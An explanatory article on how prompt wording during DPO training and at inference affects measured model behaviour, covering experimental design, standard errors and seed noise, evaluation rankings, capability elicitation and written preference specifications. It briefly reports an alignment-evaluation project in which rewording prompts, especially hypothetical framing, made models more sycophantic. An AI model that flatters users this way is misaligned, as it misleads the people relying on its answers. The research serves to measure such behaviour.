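*Olmo 3* (2025) lists the sources of the DPO prompts, including 30,248 from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives default system prompts on its model cards. The card for *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO* has "You are a helpful AI assistant." The card for the 7-billion-parameter version, *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think DPO*, has a longer prompt with the model's name, its developer and a date cutoff. Ai2 doesn't say on either card whether these prompts were present during DPO, but readers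 could look for the answer in the training code, which Ai2 also releases.

Both cards contain sample code that sends the model a question without applying the chat template. A user who copies it loses both the default system prompt and the role markers. The card for the larger model also has an example that applies the template, so two users who follow that card can end up with different inference prompts.

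Research code can be more complete than a model release. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to select data for online DPO, comes with its exact judge prompts, configuration files, seeds and evaluation commands. Another researcher can use these to regenerate many of the prompts instead of guessing them from a description.

### A test that crosses training and inference prompts

To measure prompt interaction on multiple-choice questions, researchers could train models by DPO under four conditions:

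- "Select the best answer" before every question
- "Choose the correct option" before every question
- "Select the best answer" with an irrelevant sentence added
- a paraphrase drawn at random from a set of 20 for each pair

The irrelevant sentence tests for conditionalisation, which would make a model do much better with that sentence than without it. All four conditions use the same pairs and starting model, and every answer has to suit every wrapper. Otherwise the conditions would differ in what the pairs train the model to prefer, as well as in how the prompt is worded.

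Five seeds for each condition make 20 training runs. Each trained model answers the same questions under 14 inference prompts: the three fixed wrappers, ten paraphrases that appear in none of the training data, and "Reply with one letter only". As a baseline, the starting model answers the same questions under the same prompts before any DPO. The researchers should score correctness and format separately, because wording and seeds can each affect format without affecting correctness.

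Available compute limits how large a model can be tested. Training the smaller Apertus model by online DPO took 24 computing nodes for up to 12 hours, and few groups could repeat that 20 times. Training a small model on fixed pairs with LoRA would take much less compute, although the results might not hold for larger models.

#### Sampling error

Suppose that a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly. The standard error of that score is

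√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0145

or about 1.4 percentage points. The interaction combines four scores by addition and subtraction. If each score came from its own 1,000 questions, the four errors would be independent and their variances would add, giving a standard error of √4 × 1.45, or 2.9 points. The 95% interval would be about 5.7 points either side of the estimate. An interaction of 16 points, as in the earlier invented example, would be unmistakable, but one of 5 points could be chance.

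Reusing the same questions for all four scores can reduce this error. For each question, count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and calculate

d = a₁₁ − a₁₂ − a₂₁ + a₂₂

where the subscripts stand for the training and inference prompts, as before. The average of d is the interaction. A question that is easy enough for every model under every prompt gives d = 0, as does one that always defeats them, so differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel.

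Suppose that d is +1 on 9% of 1,000 questions, −1 on 6% and zero on the rest. The interaction is then 3 points, with a standard error of √[(0.15 − 0.03²)/1,000], or 1.2 points. If each score came from a separate set of 1,000 questions, 3 points would be only about one standard error from zero. In general, if the four accuracies are equal and the correlation between any two sets of answers is ρ, using the same questions for all four scores multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ).

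#### Counting seeds

Adding more questions doesn't reduce seed noise. Suppose switching to another inference prompt lowers accuracy, and the size of the drop has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. The interaction is the difference between the average drops under two training prompts. With R seeds per training prompt, seed noise alone gives this difference a standard error of 3√(2/R), which is 4.2 points for one seed and 1.9 for five.

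A researcher might instead treat five seeds and 1,000 questions as 5,000 independent answers. The standard error for separate questions would then appear to be 2.9/√5, or 1.3 points, which is smaller than the seed noise alone. To avoid this, researchers should calculate the effect of changing the inference prompt within each trained model and treat each model as one observation.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind for DPO. It trained a model to describe its own internal activations in words, using five seeds, and subtracted each seed's score after SFT from its score after DPO. On one measure the average gain was 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across the five seeds. The standard error is therefore about 0.004, so the gain is very unlikely to be seed noise.

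Researchers should also count paraphrases separately from questions. A test with thousands of questions but only two paraphrases gives precise results for those two and little evidence about any others. Four training prompts and 14 inference prompts give 546 different two-by-two interactions, so about 27 would be significant at the 5% level even if none were real. Researchers should therefore choose the main comparison before they train anything.

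### One evaluation prompt can change the ranking

A shared test prompt may suit some models better than others. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) ranked five models on eight tasks, first with a shared prompt and then with instructions that software had optimised for each model. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.23 and ranged from −0.40 to 0.95. With optimised prompts, an open model with 8 billion parameters replaced a closed commercial model in first place on GSM8K.

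With only five models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau by 0.2, and a tiny difference in scores can cause a swap. Sadjoli and colleagues also ran each optimisation only once, so they can't tell how much the rankings would change if they repeated the search. They did not fine-tune any of the models.

The same problem arises when a researcher compares two DPO models under one prompt, because that prompt may resemble one model's training prompt more than the other's. Even a comparison of one model before and after DPO can depend on the prompt, as in Ahuja and colleagues' tests of Tülu 3.

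Whether to optimise the prompt for each model depends on the purpose of the test. A company choosing a model for its product will tune the prompt anyway, so it should compare the candidates after giving each the same amount of prompt tuning, using test questions that were not used for tuning. A researcher studying the effect of a training wrapper is better off testing every model with the same fixed set of several prompts, since separate tuning would mix the effect of training with chance differences in how well each prompt search went.

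Alignment evaluations also have this difficulty. In a five-day project in 2026, researchers reworded seven prompts that test honesty, willingness to persuade people of harmful things, and sycophancy. They gave 14 models 26 variations, ranging from typos to changes of tone. Most effects were inconsistent across models and tests. More capable models were not clearly steadier, and deeper changes did not clearly have larger effects.

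As a control, the project repeated each original prompt 20 times. On the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost every model's score more than repetition did. The evidence was weaker on the other two tests. Presenting a question as hypothetical had the clearest single effect, making models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones. These results are suggestive at most, because there were only two or three original prompts for each test and four repeats of each variation. The project also tested finished models, so it did not measure the effect of training prompts.

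### What one prompt reveals about capability

A model that scores poorly under one prompt may still be able to do the task under another, whereas a high score shows that the model can do the task under the prompt tested, unless it has memorised the answers.

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of Olmo 3 7B on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. It solved 42% of the problems, but 78% when they started each of its answers with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 75%. The fixed opening changed no weights, so the base model already had much of the ability that reinforcement learning seemed to add.

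Which opening worked depended on earlier training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout one stage of that data and retrained the model. Starting answers with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original data. A similar edit made "Think duck duck goose" about as effective as "Think step by step". Testers who don't know the training text might never try the prompt that works best, which is another reason to publish that text. These experiments did not use DPO, but the same check would suit a DPO model. Testers could give the reference model several prompts and openings and see how much of DPO's gain remains.

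Fine-tuning can also appear to remove an ability that the model still has. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's SFT experiments, all 12 fine-tuned models they compared did worse at commonsense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When the researchers used a more restricted answer format for the same questions, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points.

The opposite mistake is to credit a model with a broader skill than it has learned. Liu and colleagues trained their models on survey questions with numbered options, then changed the test prompt. Rewording the instruction had little effect on how closely the models' opinions followed the training data. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened this relationship considerably, particularly when DPO or reinforcement learning had followed SFT. Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the relationship. The models had apparently learned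 to favour certain option numbers as well as, or instead of, the opinions attached to them.

Models that fit the training data equally well can also differ in how well they follow new instructions. In another SFT experiment, a researcher trained copies of GPT-4o-mini to classify the same 256 tweets as positive or negative, using different labels. All the copies fitted the training data almost perfectly. Copies trained with natural labels, such as "Positive" and "Negative", could also follow a new instruction to give the opposite answer, but copies trained with "Horizontal" and "Vertical" could not.

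In a safety test for a dangerous ability, a model's failure under one prompt is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Testers should try several inference prompts and, if they fine-tune the model to bring out the ability, several training wrappers as well. A user with a fixed prompt can test the model with just that prompt.

### Turning preferences into a written specification

Another approach puts the preferences into the inference prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) starts with about 20 preference pairs. A language model proposes rules that would explain the choices, such as preferring answers that admit uncertainty. Software groups similar rules, removes duplicates and keeps those that predict the preferred answer in other pairs. A language model then turns the best rules into a system prompt of 150 to 300 words.

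A comparison with DPO used Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct and seven datasets. Each DPO model trained on 1,000 pairs, or 900 for the smallest dataset. A judge model preferred the answers written under the specification in 58% to 83% of comparisons, averaging 75%.

The advantage is less clear when each method is compared with the original model. On average, the specification won 70% of those comparisons and DPO won 71%. On a dataset of general requests for help, the specification won only 55% and DPO won 70%. Yet the specification also won 58% of direct comparisons with DPO on that dataset, which could be due to chance. The judge's preferences were often circular, and nobody checked them against human ratings. The researchers tried only one DPO recipe, so better settings might have changed the outcome.

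Krishnan and colleagues expect written specifications to work best when a few rules can capture the preferences. People can read and edit the rules, which they can't do with trained weights. But the model has to process the extra text with every request, and it may not follow the rules reliably.

The wording of the specification also matters. In an earlier comparison on five of the datasets, the researchers presented the rules either as a descriptive paragraph or as a numbered list. With randomly chosen pairs, the paragraph version beat DPO 69.8% of the time, and the list version beat it 46.6% of the time. The paragraph also did better with three of the four other ways of choosing pairs, but the list did better with the fourth. Someone who publishes the rules without the exact prompt that presents them has again left out part of the specification.
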